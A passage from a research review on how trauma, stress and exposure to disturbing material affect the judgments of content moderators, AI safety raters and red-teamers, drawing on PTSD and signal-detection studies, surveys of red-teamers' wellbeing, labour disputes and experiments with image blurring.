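| Anxiety just after the first interview | Higher on one of the forms | t = 2.00, p ≤ 0.048 |
| Cortisol, a stress hormone, at its peak | Higher on the risk form for the infant, but not for the older child | Correlation of 0.21 |

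The number of critical incidents explained only about 6% of the variation in how workers ranked the risk. The link with symptoms was probably stronger, with a test statistic that corresponds to a correlation of roughly 0.3 to 0.4, depending on whether the team counted workers or individual assessments.

Workers with more symptoms also became more anxious during the interviews, although anxiety was associated with seeing more risk. Lasting symptoms and momentary anxiety may therefore have opposite effects on the same person's judgment.

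Regehr and LeBlanc did not expect the result for symptoms. They suggest that workers with PTSD may become inured to tragedy, or may filter out information that points to risk. Becoming inured would raise the threshold, while filtering would weaken discrimination. The experiment can't show which happened, because it had only two cases, both involving suspected abuse. The review gives no correct answer for either case, so the workers who saw less risk may have been right.

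A contrast effect could also explain the result for critical incidents, since a worker who has dealt with a child's death may find welts mild by comparison. Workers who had experienced more incidents were also calmer in the interviews, as one would expect if they had got used to such situations.

The original paper, *The influence of clinicians' previous trauma exposure on their assessment* (Regehr, LeBlanc and colleagues, 2010), found no link between the workers' age or education and their scores on the forms. But the workers were apparently volunteers, and researchers can't randomly assign symptoms. The team also tested several measures of stress against two forms, so some of the weaker results could be due to chance.

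Child protection workers' emotional state affected their risk assessments even when they used official forms. Leblanc, Regehr and colleagues (2012), in *Stress Responses and Decision Making in Child Protection Workers*, concluded that a worker's stress affects the results of some risk forms more than others. A moderator's mood might likewise affect answers to some questions in a moderation policy more than others.

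Professionals also disagree widely about such cases, which makes a modest effect of distress hard to detect. *An Ecological Model for High-Risk Professional Decision-Making in Mental Health* describes a Canadian experiment in which 71 social workers and students assessed two actors playing suicidal patients. About a third of them would have sent the first patient, an adolescent, to hospital, and about two thirds would have sent the second, a chronically depressed woman.

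### Trained tasks hold up better

The group's other three experiments tested people on tasks they had practised. Among 84 police recruits who responded to a simulated domestic dispute, trauma symptoms were almost uncorrelated with experts' ratings of their performance (0.06 and 0.08). Among 113 police communicators, who answer emergency calls, those with more symptoms made slightly more mistakes with the code words for letters, but only after a distressing call.

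The third experiment, with 22 paramedics, found no reliable link between symptoms and performance. But some of the correlations were 0.30 or higher, so a larger study might have found one.

Regehr and LeBlanc conclude that PTSD may affect risk assessments that require professional judgment, but they found no evidence that it directly affects overall performance on highly trained tasks. If the same is true of moderators, PTSD would again affect how they apply a policy's vague terms more than how they apply its clear rules. However, this comparison is between different jobs, and a better test would give the same moderators both kinds of decision.

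### Reading threat into ambiguous material

Kimble, Kaufman and colleagues (2002) asked 28 Vietnam veterans to finish 33 sentences with the first word that came to mind (*Sentence completion test in combat veterans with and without PTSD*). For example, "He was almost hit by a..." could end with "rock" or "bullet". The 14 veterans with PTSD gave more military endings than the 14 without it. Those with PTSD had also seen more combat, but the difference remained after adjusting for this.

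All the veterans had just looked at military pictures, and the team had no answers from before then for comparison, so the bias may appear only after a reminder of the trauma. Moderators get such reminders throughout the day if their queue resembles the material that upset them.

A much larger online survey also linked PTSD symptoms to seeing threats. *Threat-Related Interpretation Biases and Intolerance of Uncertainty in Individuals Exposed to Trauma* (Arditte Hall and Arditte, 2024) covered 342 adults who had experienced trauma, nearly half of whom probably had PTSD. Those with more severe PTSD symptoms found ambiguous sentences more threatening. Because ambiguous sentences have no correct reading, both studies show a bias towards threat, but not whether people had become worse at recognising real threats.

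Tests of recognizing emotions in faces do have correct answers. In *Earthquake Brain*, Bell, Colhoun and colleagues (2017) studied people who had lived through the 2010 and 2011 earthquakes in Canterbury, New Zealand. They compared 28 survivors with PTSD, 89 survivors who were coping well, and 50 people tested before the earthquakes. Participants saw each face for half a second and chose one of five emotions or "neutral". The table shows how well each group told angry faces from neutral ones, calculated from the published averages.

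| Group | Angry faces recognised | Neutral faces mistaken for angry | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earthquakes and PTSD | 56% | 10% | 1.42 | 0.56 |
| Earthquakes, no PTSD | 60% | 12% | 1.43 | 0.46 |
| Tested before the earthquakes | 40% | 4% | 1.46 | 0.98 |

These calculations are rough, because participants had six answers to choose from. They suggest that people who had been through the earthquakes had a lower threshold for seeing anger, but were no better at telling it from a neutral expression. PTSD made no clear difference. If the same were true of moderators, an employer couldn't rely on signs of illness to identify the people whose judgments had changed.

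The comparison with the earlier group is weak, though. A sixth of the faces in that group's test were neutral, compared with a third in the later version the earthquake groups took, and the mix of items can change thresholds by itself. The earthquake groups were also far better at recognising sadness, which an increased sensitivity to threat doesn't explain. Bell and colleagues got the same results when they used only the first 96 faces the earthquake groups saw, but those faces came in random order, so about a third were presumably still neutral.

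PTSD also made little difference to accuracy in a study of American veterans. *Angry and Fearful Face Conflict Effects in Post-traumatic Stress Disorder* (Ashley and Swick, 2019) found that 23 veterans with PTSD and 23 military controls recognised about 82% of angry faces in both groups. The researchers had excluded people with error rates above 25%, which could hide a reduced ability to tell expressions apart, but this rule removed similar numbers from each group.

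An apparent bias towards anger can also come from a change in what people notice. *Evidence for Anger Saliency during the Recognition of Chimeric Facial Expressions* tested young Ebola survivors with faces that combined two expressions. Survivors were more likely than others to see anger, but generally only when part of the face was angry. The researchers concluded that signs of anger stood out more to the survivors, and that they did not simply tend to answer "angry".

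People with trauma symptoms may also look away from threats. *Enhanced Attentional Bias Variability in Post-Traumatic Stress Disorder* cites some experiments in which people with PTSD paid more attention to threatening material, others in which they avoided it, and one that found no bias. During rocket attacks on Israel, the civilians in the greatest danger turned their attention away from words like "dead", according to *Emotion and cognition interactions in PTSD*. A moderator who looks away from the worst part of a video could miss the detail that determines whether it breaks a rule.

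Distress could also slow moderators down. In *Neurophysiology of threat processing bias in combat‐related post‐traumatic stress disorder*, veterans with PTSD took longer than other veterans to decide whether threatening images were real or scrambled, although both groups were highly accurate. Their task was simpler than moderation, and a moderator who slowed down in the same way might have to rush other decisions to meet a quota.

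### The threat of an electric shock

Researchers can't ethically give people PTSD, so some experiments make them briefly anxious instead. In *Acute threat enhances perceptual sensitivity without affecting the decision criterion*, de Voogd, Hagenberg and colleagues (2022) asked 52 people whether they had seen a striped pattern that a second image quickly covered. On half of the trials, the colour of a dot signalled that they might get a shock. People detected the pattern slightly better under threat (d′ = 1.66) than when they were safe (d′ = 1.55), but their criterion, meaning how readily they reported seeing the pattern, did not reliably change.

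The same experiment varied how often the pattern had appeared in earlier trials. The criterion was 0.53 after the pattern had been rare and 0.20 after it had been common. This difference of 0.33 is about eight times the difference between the threat and safety conditions, which was about 0.04.

Threat seems to affect people's threshold for acting when they have to act quickly. In *Neural Dynamics of Shooting Decisions and the Switch from Freeze to Fight*, participants had to shoot an opponent who drew a gun but not one who drew a phone. The threat of a shock made them more likely to shoot armed opponents and, in the larger of the two experiments, unarmed ones too. Since both rates rose in that experiment, the threshold for shooting probably fell. Adolescents showed the same pattern in *Neural patterns of threat response in adolescents*.

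In *Emotional, physiological, biochemical, and behavioral responses to acute stress and uncertainty*, a study of military personnel, participants under threat told friends from enemies as accurately as before, but they responded sooner and with less confidence.

Time pressure may explain some of the disagreement. Participants in the striped-pattern experiment had to wait four seconds before answering, so they had no reason to hurry. Moderators have quotas, so in this respect they are more like the people in the shooting tasks. But a moderator is not in danger from a post, and an employer may penalise wrong removals as well as misses.

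*Physiological stress differentially impacts cognitive performance* reports that in simulated police encounters with people in a mental health crisis, officers with lower physical arousal were more likely to make errors involving lethal force. This fits the idea that numbness can harm judgment, although low arousal during one encounter is not the same as the lasting numbness of PTSD.

### Shooting decisions after images and news of an attack

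In a laboratory experiment reported in *Psychological impact of mass violence depends on affective tone of media content* (Wormwood, Lin and colleagues, 2019), all participants saw images of a terrorist attack and then did a shooting task. They were worse at telling armed people from unarmed ones when the images came with negative headlines, such as "Not Since 9/11", than when they came with positive ones, such as "Boston Strong".

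*Personal relevance affects the perceived immorality of politically-charged threats* reports that participants in the group's 2016 experiment shot more unarmed people after seeing images of the Boston Marathon bombing than a control group did. In the bombing group, these wrong shots were linked to how personally relevant participants found the attack. The increase alone can't show whether participants became worse at telling armed people from unarmed people or more willing to shoot.

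The 2019 study followed 91 people in the Boston area through three sessions around the first anniversary of the bombing. *Correction* (Wormwood, Lin and colleagues, 2021) fixed a data error that had affected the original results. When recent news about the marathon was more negative in tone, participants were more distressed and worse at distinguishing armed from unarmed people, but their criterion (their overall tendency to favor one response over the other) did not reliably change. The result for distinguishing armed from unarmed people was not statistically significant after adjusting for multiple tests.

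Time could also explain that result. The news became more positive from session to session, while people's distress faded and they gained practice at the task. The analysis did not account for the order of the sessions.

People were more ready to shoot when there was more newspaper coverage. But they were also less distressed at those times, so greater distress can't explain why they were more ready to shoot. The team measured what newspapers had published rather than what each person had read.

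### Exhaustion and burnout

The effect of burnout on decisions is harder to predict because its components could act differently. An exhausted moderator might forget an exception in the policy or stop watching a video too early. A cynical one might see no point in flagging a borderline post, or might choose whichever answer an auditor is likely to accept. Regehr and LeBlanc's experiments measured trauma symptoms, anxiety and cortisol, so they provide only indirect evidence about burnout.

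Their review cites a meta-analysis that found a mild to moderate link between PTSD and poorer memory for emotionally neutral information, especially words. Moderators rely on their memory of long policies, so even a small loss could affect their decisions. But most people with PTSD still score within the normal range on standard tests of memory and attention.

Short-term stress mainly affected complex tasks. After a distressing simulated call, police communicators were slower and less accurate at a task in which they had to ignore a word's meaning and report the size of its letters, but their spelling did not get worse. The distressing call always came second, so practice may have hidden some of the harm.

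After a stressful scenario, the paramedics recorded more observations and procedures that were not part of it, but they did not leave out more of what had happened. A moderator who made similar errors might remember a weapon that was not in a video and wrongly remove the video.

Distress does not always make people less accurate. *Post-traumatic stress symptoms are associated with better performance on a delayed match-to-position task* found that people with more symptoms had better visual memory, so exhaustion and trauma probably need separate study.

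### How similar are moderators?

Child protection workers' decisions are the closest match to moderators', because both groups assess harm to other people under official rules. Many of the people in the PTSD studies had been in danger themselves and may have learned to look for threats to their own safety. This could explain why trauma symptoms were associated with seeing more threat in the sentence experiments but less risk to a child in the interviews.

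Even so, a child protection worker spends 15 minutes with a parent who may be hostile, while a moderator often has only seconds with a post and can't ask questions. Moderators also make hundreds of decisions a day under audit. Repeated correction could limit any change in their threshold, or teach them to follow the auditor's standard even when an item no longer upsets them.

In an international survey by Gauthier and colleagues, about a quarter of moderators scored above the questionnaire's cut-off for PTSD, so an effect limited to people with symptoms could still matter. As an invented example, suppose that symptoms raise the criterion by 0.2 for a moderator who would otherwise flag 90% of harmful items and 10% of harmless ones. That moderator would then flag about 86% and 7%, and so miss about 40% more harmful items than before. If a quarter of the team changed in this way, the team's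 overall miss rate would rise only from 10% to about 11%.

Employers could look for such effects by comparing moderators' symptoms with their decisions on hidden items whose correct labels are known. They would need to measure both repeatedly, because a bad audit score can also cause distress, especially if a moderator's job depends on it. They would also need to keep symptom reports from managers, or some of the most distressed moderators might hide their symptoms.

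## What is different for people who rate or provoke harmful AI outputs?

Red-teamers prompt AI systems to produce much of the disturbing material they see, sometimes while playing an abuser or a victim. Their job is to get harmful answers, so a worse answer counts as better work. Some describe intrusive thoughts, guilt and constant watchfulness, as moderators do, but the main survey of these workers included only nine red-teamers. No published study seems to have measured how safety raters' or red-teamers' thresholds for calling something harmful change over time. The studies below measured health and feelings or collected workers' accounts, and none tested whether exposure changed judgments.

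### Asking for the harm

Unlike content moderators, who review material that already exists, AI red-teamers may prompt the harmful content they judge. In *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge*, Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues (2024) describe how a red-teamer may take on the persona of a harasser, racist or trafficker, plan what that person would try, and then judge the output. Some read the writings of hate groups beforehand to learn how members talk. Red-teamers also play vulnerable users, such as someone with a history of eating disorders who wants dieting advice.

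Many safety raters only read and label, but some also write. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* draws on more than 50 interviews with contractors for Outlier, a platform owned by the data company Scale AI, and for Outlier's competitors. Nearly all the interviewees helped train language models, for example by writing prompts or evaluating replies. Disturbing material can also come up in tasks unrelated to safety. *Behind generative AI curtain is gruelling, low-paid human work* (2025), an AFP report published in Dawn, gives the example of a system that learns to write autopsy reports from material that people have sorted and annotated.

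Red-teamers have some control over what they see because they write the requests. Surprise seems to keep reactions strong, so people who choose the topic might get used to the material faster than moderators with an unpredictable queue. But unlike moderators, red-teamers also have a reason to feel guilty, because they caused the harmful reply.

The mix of replies also depends on the red-teamer's skill and on the model, and harmful replies become rarer as developers make a model safer. In the experiments with coloured dots, people who got no feedback widened a category when examples of it became rare. Nobody seems to have tested whether red-teamers do the same, but one who moves to a safer model might start to count milder replies as harmful, which would make the improvement look smaller than it is.

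### Nine red-teamers in a survey of 67

*AURA* (Zhang, Amores and colleagues, 2024) gives the most detailed account of the work. Between June and August 2023, the team surveyed 67 people who moderated content, labeled data or red-teamed AI systems, and interviewed 22. It later discussed its recommendations with 14 workers in two workshops. The team recruited participants through technology companies, their vendors and personal referrals. More than three quarters of the survey respondents were full-time employees, so the sample provides little evidence about crowdworkers.

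The jobs overlapped a good deal. Of the nine red-teamers in the survey, four did only red-teaming, one also labeled data, and four did all three kinds of work.

Forty-one of the 67 respondents reviewed or generated content for 30 to 40 hours a week, and 30 spent more than four hours a day on it without interruption. The red-teamers reported much shorter hours, with a median of 15 hours a week and 1.5 uninterrupted hours a day. Zhang and colleagues suggest this was because red-teaming was not yet an established full-time job. Several red-teamers expected their workload to grow, so the 2023 figures may not reflect current hours.

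Respondents with longer exposure slept worse. Weekly hours of exposure explained about 13% of the variation in sleep quality, and uninterrupted hours explained about 18%. Average sleep quality was still between "fair" and "good", and nightmares, flashbacks and intrusive thoughts were rare on average (2.56 on a seven-point scale).

Some people had lasting problems that the averages don't show. Two respondents kept going over past decisions outside work and had intrusive thoughts and guilt. Another could no longer watch or listen to stories involving violence or danger to children. One interviewee felt both hardened and hypersensitive, which fits the earlier evidence that reactions can weaken and strengthen in the same person.

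Zhang and colleagues also report that the better people were at red-teaming, the worse they could feel about making a model produce harmful output. They call this moral injury, meaning distress from doing or witnessing something that violates one's own values. The finding comes from interviews, only seven of them with people who did red-teaming, and the team did not measure skill or guilt. When the team presented its list of challenges to the workshop groups, moral injury was among the three that participants agreed with least strongly. However, only one of the 14 participants described their role as AI testing, so most may never have had reason to feel this kind of guilt.

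One red-teamer found it reassuring to use a prepared list of prompts because someone else had thought of them. If writing the prompts is part of what harms red-teamers, having one person write them and another send them might help, although the writer would still bear some of the harm.

The study's most direct evidence on judgment is one interviewee's remark that becoming hardened to harmful content through frequent exposure can cloud a person's judgment. The paper gives no example of a decision that changed. The remark could mean that people need to see more severe content before they judge it harmful, or that they become less able to tell harmful content from harmless content.

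All 67 respondents had access to professional support such as therapy, and 48 had used it, including five of the nine red-teamers. One interviewee said wellbeing sessions were not open to vendors' staff.

### Lessons from actors and soldiers

Pendse, Gergle and colleagues (2025) argue in *When Testing AI Tests Us* that employers should treat red-teamers' mental health as a workplace safety issue. They present no new data on red-teamers and base their argument on other occupations in which people take an active part in something distressing.

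The paper compares red-teamers with American veterans, among others. Veterans who had killed someone in war had more PTSD symptoms, even after researchers adjusted for their exposure to violence. Because red-teamers harm nobody, the paper also cites a virtual-reality version of Stanley Milgram's 1963 obedience experiment. Participants gave electric shocks to a virtual woman when she answered questions wrongly, and they showed physical signs of stress although they knew she wasn't real. The stress was weaker, but still present, when they could communicate with her only through text.

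This makes it plausible that asking a chatbot for abusive text is stressful in itself. But the virtual woman was the victim of the participants' actions, while red-teamers often ask for text that has no victim in the conversation. The experiment also measured stress during only one session, so it can't show whether the effect lasts or builds up.

Actors are probably a closer match to red-teamers. Pendse and colleagues cite cases in which performers confused a character's thoughts with their own or had nightmares about the character's traumas. Actors use "de-roling", practices that remind them who they are outside the role, and talk with others afterwards about how it felt. For red-teamers, Pendse and colleagues suggest separate computer profiles for the work, regular group discussions, varied assignments, and support staff who know the job. They did not test any of these measures on red-teamers.

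Playing a role might also affect how a red-teamer judges the model's output. Someone who has spent an hour thinking like an abuser may find the output milder than a colleague would, or may be more alert to what an abuser could do with it. Researchers could test this by asking red-teamers to label the outputs they provoked immediately and again a week later, mixed with outputs other people provoked.

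The paper sometimes overstates the evidence. It states that 93.1% of moderators in the online survey by Spence and colleagues had moderate to severe distress, but the survey found 34.6% in that range. The 93.1% appears to include everyone outside the healthy range, even people with only mild symptoms. The paper also cites AURA when it lists nightmares and intrusive thoughts among red-teamers' problems, but in AURA these were rare on average across all workers.

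These papers are also not independent. Jina Suh of Microsoft Research co-wrote AURA as well as Pendse and colleagues' paper and Gillespie and colleagues' essay, and the two later works rely on AURA for their claims about red-teamers. Gillespie and colleagues themselves say there is little empirical research on the psychological effects of the work.

### Forty-five minutes with a stereotype

Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping*, ran an experiment with 20 students and graduates of universities outside Seoul, whom many South Koreans stereotype as less able. Each participant spent 45 minutes red-teaming a commercial chatbot by trying to get it to express this prejudice. They completed the same psychological scales just before and just after.

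The table gives the size of each change in standard deviations. The last two sizes are calculated from the published test statistics.

| Measure | Change after the task | Size | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distress | Rose | 1.08 | < 0.001 |
| Negative emotions | Rose | 1.00 | < 0.001 |
| Awareness of being stigmatized | Rose | 0.71 | 0.005 |
| Esteem for one's own group | Fell | 0.47 | 0.049 |
| Personal self-esteem | No reliable change | 0.27 | 0.241 |
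| Positive emotions | No reliable change | 0.08 | 0.708 |

The rise in distress is large and unlikely to be due to chance. The fall in esteem for the group is much less certain, because a strict correction for testing six measures would require a p-value below about 0.008.

The experiment had no control group, so it can't separate the effect of red-teaming from the effect of thinking about a painful stereotype for 45 minutes. A second group could have discussed the stereotype without a chatbot, and a third could have red-teamed the model about a group they didn't belong to. The researchers excluded seven applicants whose answers suggested a risk of retraumatization, so an employer without such screening might see worse reactions. The researchers did not repeat the scales later. They recommended follow-up support for five participants because of their reactions, but nobody reported sustained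 distress afterwards.

The evidence of benefits comes from interviews, in which participants described pride, a sense of protecting others and a better understanding of what AI systems can get wrong. Of the 20 participants, 14 said that 45 minutes was too short. The scales did not show higher self-esteem or more positive emotions. People may find a task worthwhile without enjoying it, or they may describe it too favorably when talking to the researchers who designed it.

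Participants could be upset whether they succeeded or failed. One said an attempt worked so well that it made them angry. Others felt relieved when the chatbot refused to express the prejudice, but one who never succeeded felt ashamed of repeatedly trying to make it agree that people like them were inferior.

Participants also judged their own attempts, rating 52 of the 82 as successful, 16 as unsuccessful and 14 as ambiguous. They had particular trouble judging replies that presented the stereotype as statistics or logical argument. Many set aside their hurt and classified these replies as safe. Some also began to wonder whether the prejudiced statements were true.

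Kim and colleagues cite an earlier study in which members of a stereotyped group rated the same conversations as more harmful than other people did. If distress makes members of such groups leave a red team, the remaining team could be more lenient because of survivor bias.

### What Anthropic asked its workers in 2022

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022), an early attempt to measure how this work affects people. The researchers hired 324 crowdworkers in the United States between November 2021 and June 2022. The workers tried to make an AI assistant behave badly and chose the more harmful of two replies after each turn. Anthropic did not define "harmful", so the workers used their own standards.

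The company interviewed trust and safety professionals first and adopted several of their suggestions. It warned workers about the content, let them choose topics they could tolerate, and encouraged breaks and limits on exposure. A smaller group, which reviewed transcripts of other people's red-teaming attempts, had some protections that the red-teamers did not. These reviewers earned at least $20 an hour with no quota, could preview and skip a transcript, and shared a chat channel with the researchers. Most of the red-teamers worked through Amazon's Mechanical Turk and were paid per set of five conversations.

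The wellbeing survey also covered only the review task. Reviewers rated how strongly the task had made them feel each of ten emotions, from 0 ("not at all") to 4 ("very"). Average scores were 0.31 for upset, 0.24 each for ashamed, nervous and afraid, and 0.16 for hostile. The highest were 1.73 for attentive and 1.33 for active. Some reviewers added that the work was fun.

These scores are low, but they came from 49 responses by 15 people, who answered through the chat channel they shared with the researchers. People who disliked the work could also stop. The published averages don't show whether feelings changed as reviewers read more. Anthropic planned to track this by sending the survey after every 100 conversations, but responses were sporadic. The shame score doesn't measure guilt over one's own requests, because reviewers were answering about transcripts they had read. Ganguli and colleagues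 write that red-teamers enjoyed their task too, but give no comparable scores.

The study is more useful for showing how the form of a judgment affects what exposure could do to it. If both replies start to seem milder by the same amount, a worker will still choose the same one as more harmful. Comparisons are therefore protected from a simple change in threshold, but not from weaker discrimination. When one reply is harmful and the other harmless, signal detection theory gives the chance of a correct choice as

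P(correct) = Φ(d′ / √2)

where Φ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given value. The imaginary rater from the start of this report, with a d′ of 2.56, would choose correctly 96% of the time. With a higher threshold and almost the same discrimination (d′ = 2.49), the rater would still score 96%, but with weaker discrimination (d′ = 1.68) the score would fall to 88%.

Anthropic's workers also rated how successful each of their own attempts was, from 0 to 4, and those ratings have no such protection. A worker who has become used to harmful replies might rate the same reply lower, while one who wants an attempt to count as a success might rate it higher. A scoring model tended to rate attempts as more harmful when workers had rated them as more successful, though with a lot of variation. But Anthropic had trained that model on the workers' own comparisons, so its scores are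 not an independent check.

Anthropic released 38,961 of these attempts to provoke harmful outputs. About 50 people made roughly 80% of them, or around 600 each, which would be enough to look for changes in the most active workers. The released data identify each worker by an anonymous number but don't include dates or the order of the attempts, so outside researchers can't tell what a worker had already seen before a given attempt. Anthropic kept the raw data and might be able to tell.

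### What laboratories have published since

Later statements by AI companies mostly concern what red-teamers should receive. According to Pendse and colleagues, OpenAI stresses mental health resources, fair pay and informed consent when it describes its work with outside red-teamers. Four red-teamers from Meta told a hacker conference in 2024 that people should be kind to their red teams, because red-teamers deal with some of humanity's worst subjects. Microsoft guidance cited by Gillespie and colleagues calls the work "mentally taxing". Such statements acknowledge the risk but don't show how many people become ill or whether the support works.

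Whether people use support is a poor measure of whether they need it. The organizers of a large public red-teaming event in 2023 had therapists on call. Nobody consulted them, and the organizers took this as a sign that the event was safe. Gillespie and colleagues object that people may avoid help because of stigma, and that employees may also avoid it because they fear for their jobs.

Developers also use AI for some red-teaming. This could reduce people's exposure, but Gillespie and colleagues warn that it might draw money and attention away from the people who still do it.

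### Low pay and lawsuits

The best-known case concerns Kenyan workers who labeled text so that OpenAI could build a filter for harmful content. Time magazine reported in January 2023 that the outsourcing firm Sama had paid them about $1.32 to $2 an hour after tax to read descriptions of child sexual abuse, torture and suicide. Workers told Time they had to label 150 to 250 passages in a nine-hour shift, while Sama put the number at 70. Even at 250 passages, workers would have had about two minutes for each, much longer than most moderators have. All four workers Time interviewed said the job had scarred them mentally. Sama said it offered individual and group therapy. OpenAI said it had understood that workers could refuse tasks without penalty and that Sama would limit their exposure.

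Sama ended that contract early, in February 2022. Koebler (2026), in *'AI Is African Intelligence'*, reported in March that Kenyans were still doing underpaid work on AI training, moderation and sexual chatbots, and that the Data Labelers Association was fighting for better conditions.

Complaints in the United States are similar. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a 2025 report by the Communications Workers of America with the campaign group TechEquity, covers low wages, unpaid training, time pressure, unclear performance measures and a lack of mental health protections. Several of these could affect labels even if the content doesn't affect the rater. For example, a rater who doesn't know how the employer measures quality has a reason to guess what the employer wants.

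Scale AI has faced lawsuits over pay and content. In December 2024 a worker filed a proposed class action in California. According to Bloomberg Law's *AI Trainers Get Little Time to Create Safety Data, Suit Says* (2024), the complaint alleges that the company underpaid workers, misclassified them as independent contractors and gave them too little time to write safe answers to questions about self-harm and violence.

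A federal case, Schuster v. Scale AI, followed on 17 January 2025. *AI Trainers Exposed to 'Deeply Unsettling' Content File Suit* (Morgante, 2025) reports that contract workers accused Scale AI, Smart Ecosystem and Outlier AI of failing to disclose accurately how disturbing the work would be. The workers claim injuries including depression, anxiety, PTSD and moral injury, according to *Tasked with Troubling Content*, a summary by the law firm Epstein Becker Green. Scale AI told the news site TechCrunch that month that it gave workers advance notice of sensitive content, let them opt out at any time and offered wellness programs. Like the moderators' lawsuits, these claims can't show how common such injuries are.

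The latest dispute is about surveillance. *The people training AI say they're being surveilled* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the privacy group noyb filed five complaints in October 2026 over Outlier's collection of European workers' data. Scale AI rejected the allegations the next day, saying that it discloses its practices and workers agree to them. Regulators had not found any wrongdoing when the article appeared in early November.

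A platform that closely monitors a worker's exposure may still miss much of it. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) describes a workforce that includes laid-off professionals, underemployed writers, recent graduates and people who do the work after a full-time job. Someone who rates violent text for one company in the evening may moderate videos for another during the day. Researchers studying these workers' thresholds would therefore need to ask about all their jobs.

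### Why task designers leave out warnings

Many workers learn what a task contains from the person who posts it online. For *Locating Risk*, Qian, Shaw and colleagues (2025) interviewed 23 of these task designers (16 from industry and seven from universities) about how they warned workers of sensitive content. Some described the material explicitly, others hinted at it with keywords, and some thought an accurate task description was warning enough.

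Several designers said little to workers about the content because they feared that a warning would influence the answers, and one avoided a platform's sensitivity filters to get what they called "raw information". Others worried that warnings and screening would shrink the pool of workers and slow the project. Company rules often had little force, and one designer said there would be no consequences for failing to inform workers.

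Designers also guessed how much workers could tolerate. One assumed that crowdworkers were already desensitized by ordinary internet use. Another stopped asking for feedback, expecting workers to exaggerate their complaints. A designer who did ask learned that one worker blamed a task for giving him PTSD.

Leaving out warnings may not protect the data. One designer noticed more short, vague answers after failing to warn workers adequately and suspected that the content had discouraged them. Others believed that honest descriptions built a good reputation and attracted more careful workers. These were impressions from interviews, and Qian and colleagues did not compare labels collected with and without a warning.

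Warnings could also change the labels by changing who takes part. Suppose that 30 of 100 available raters are easily upset and flag 70% of borderline replies, while the other 70 flag 40%. Together they flag 49%. If a warning leads half of the easily upset raters to decline, the remaining raters flag about 45%. A researcher who compared the two sets of labels might conclude that the warning had made people more lenient, even though no individual rater's judgments had changed.

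## Do tools that shield raters change their judgments?

People rate hateful comments as less severe when software softens the wording or hides whom the comments attack. They are also worse at identifying what an image shows when it is heavily blurred and they cannot remove the blur. It is less clear whether these tools protect people. The best-controlled experiments found little or no emotional benefit, and the study with the clearest drop in distress also found a drop in accuracy. Most of the studies below measured both feelings and judgments, but in a single sitting and mostly with people who had never worked as moderators.

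### Blurred images

Dang, Riedl and Lease (2018), in *But Who Protects the Moderators?*, proposed showing moderators only as much of an image as they need to judge it. They described six versions of a moderation task but had not yet run the main study. Das, Dang and Lease (2020), in *Fast, Accurate, and Healthier*, tested the six versions on Mechanical Turk. Each worker categorized nine images (three sexual, three violent or gory and three harmless) and said whether they would allow each one on Facebook.

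The team used a Gaussian filter, which blurs an image by averaging each pixel with its neighbours. They set σ, which controls how far the averaging reaches, to 0 (no blur), 7 or 14. In three versions with the strongest blur, workers could undo it by moving a slider, clicking on a small region to reveal it permanently, or hovering the mouse over a region to reveal it for a moment.

| Version | Accuracy compared with no blur (percentage points) | Would feel emotionally drained by this work |
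|---|---|---|
| No blur | – | 40% |
| Medium blur, fixed | −11.5 | 30% |
| Strong blur, fixed | −26.9 | 19% |
| Strong blur, slider | −4.5 | 36% |
| Strong blur, click to reveal | −1.6 | 51% |
| Strong blur, hover to reveal | +0.4 | 18% |

Fixed blur made workers less accurate, and stronger blur reduced their accuracy further. Workers who could remove the blur were about as accurate as those who saw the whole image from the start, and no slower.

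The evidence on wellbeing is weaker. Workers saw nine images and then had to imagine doing the task as a job. Judging by the published percentages, each group had only 30 to 38 people, so the gap between 40% and 18% is 12 people versus seven. Average expected exhaustion was reliably lower with the hover version than with no blur, and people with the slider reported more positive emotion. But no version reliably reduced negative emotion, and the team made many comparisons, so some results could be significant by chance.

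The accuracy scores measure whether workers could distinguish nudity, gore and harmless pictures, but not whether blur changed how bad an image had to be before a worker would remove it. The team had left out ambiguous images, and the scores don't cover the question about Facebook, which comes closer to measuring a moderator's threshold.

### Greyscale and blur with working moderators

Karunakaran and Ramakrishan (2019) tested greyscale and blurred images in live review work at Google, their employer, in *Testing Stylistic Interventions to Reduce Emotional Impact of Content Moderation Workers*. Moderators reviewed ordinary images for two weeks and then modified ones for two weeks, with 76 moderators using greyscale and 37 using blur, according to Lewitzka, Liebeknecht and colleagues (2026) in *Evaluating image modification as a harm reduction approach in content moderation*. Moderators reported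 more positive emotion after the greyscale period and less after the blurred one, which they found frustrating to work with. Neither change affected negative emotion.

Everyone saw the ordinary images first, so the second fortnight may have differed in other ways, such as milder content in the queue. The moderators may also have expected the new format to help.

Later papers disagree about whether accuracy fell in this trial. Das and colleagues cite it as consistent with their own finding that fixed blur reduces moderators' accuracy, while Park and colleagues cite it as evidence that moderators performed as well as before. Das and colleagues also report that moderators still flagged the most violent and extreme images effectively in greyscale. Those images are the easiest to flag, so this is weak evidence about how well moderators flag borderline ones.

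### The Flinders experiments on modified images

Meta lets its moderators blur images or turn them grey, although access to these tools seems to vary. Lewitzka and colleagues tested whether such tools help. In their first experiment, 309 Mechanical Turk workers judged 32 images against rules based on Facebook's. The team randomly assigned each worker to see the images unmodified, in greyscale or with a fixed blur. Afterwards, the workers read neutral science articles for five minutes and pressed a key whenever one of the images came to mind.

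Anxiety and negative emotion rose by about the same amount in all three groups. The modified images did not reduce intrusions either. The blur group had about 42% more intrusions than the group that saw the originals, but the interval ran from 6% fewer to 112% more, so the difference could be chance. People in the blur group said they tried hard to imagine the missing details (3.76 on a four-point scale). The researchers suspect that people fill in what the blur removes, but they did not test this directly.

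If that happens, it could affect labels as well as feelings. Lewitzka and colleagues give the example of a viewer who mistakes a blurred figure sleeping on the ground for a corpse. A moderator who made that mistake would remove a harmless picture.

The team did find similar decisions in the three groups. Of 14 images that clearly broke the rules, participants flagged an average of 13.56 in the original format, 13.45 with blur and 13.43 in greyscale. But the study was poorly suited to finding a difference:

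- During pilot testing, the team replaced images that people could not identify when blurred, or changed the level of blur, and it chose images that drew similar judgments in every format.
- It excluded 40 people who gave a wrong answer on any of eight harmless images, and 15 who got more than three of the 14 clear violations wrong.
- The accuracy check left out ten borderline images, on which a shift in threshold would be easiest to see.

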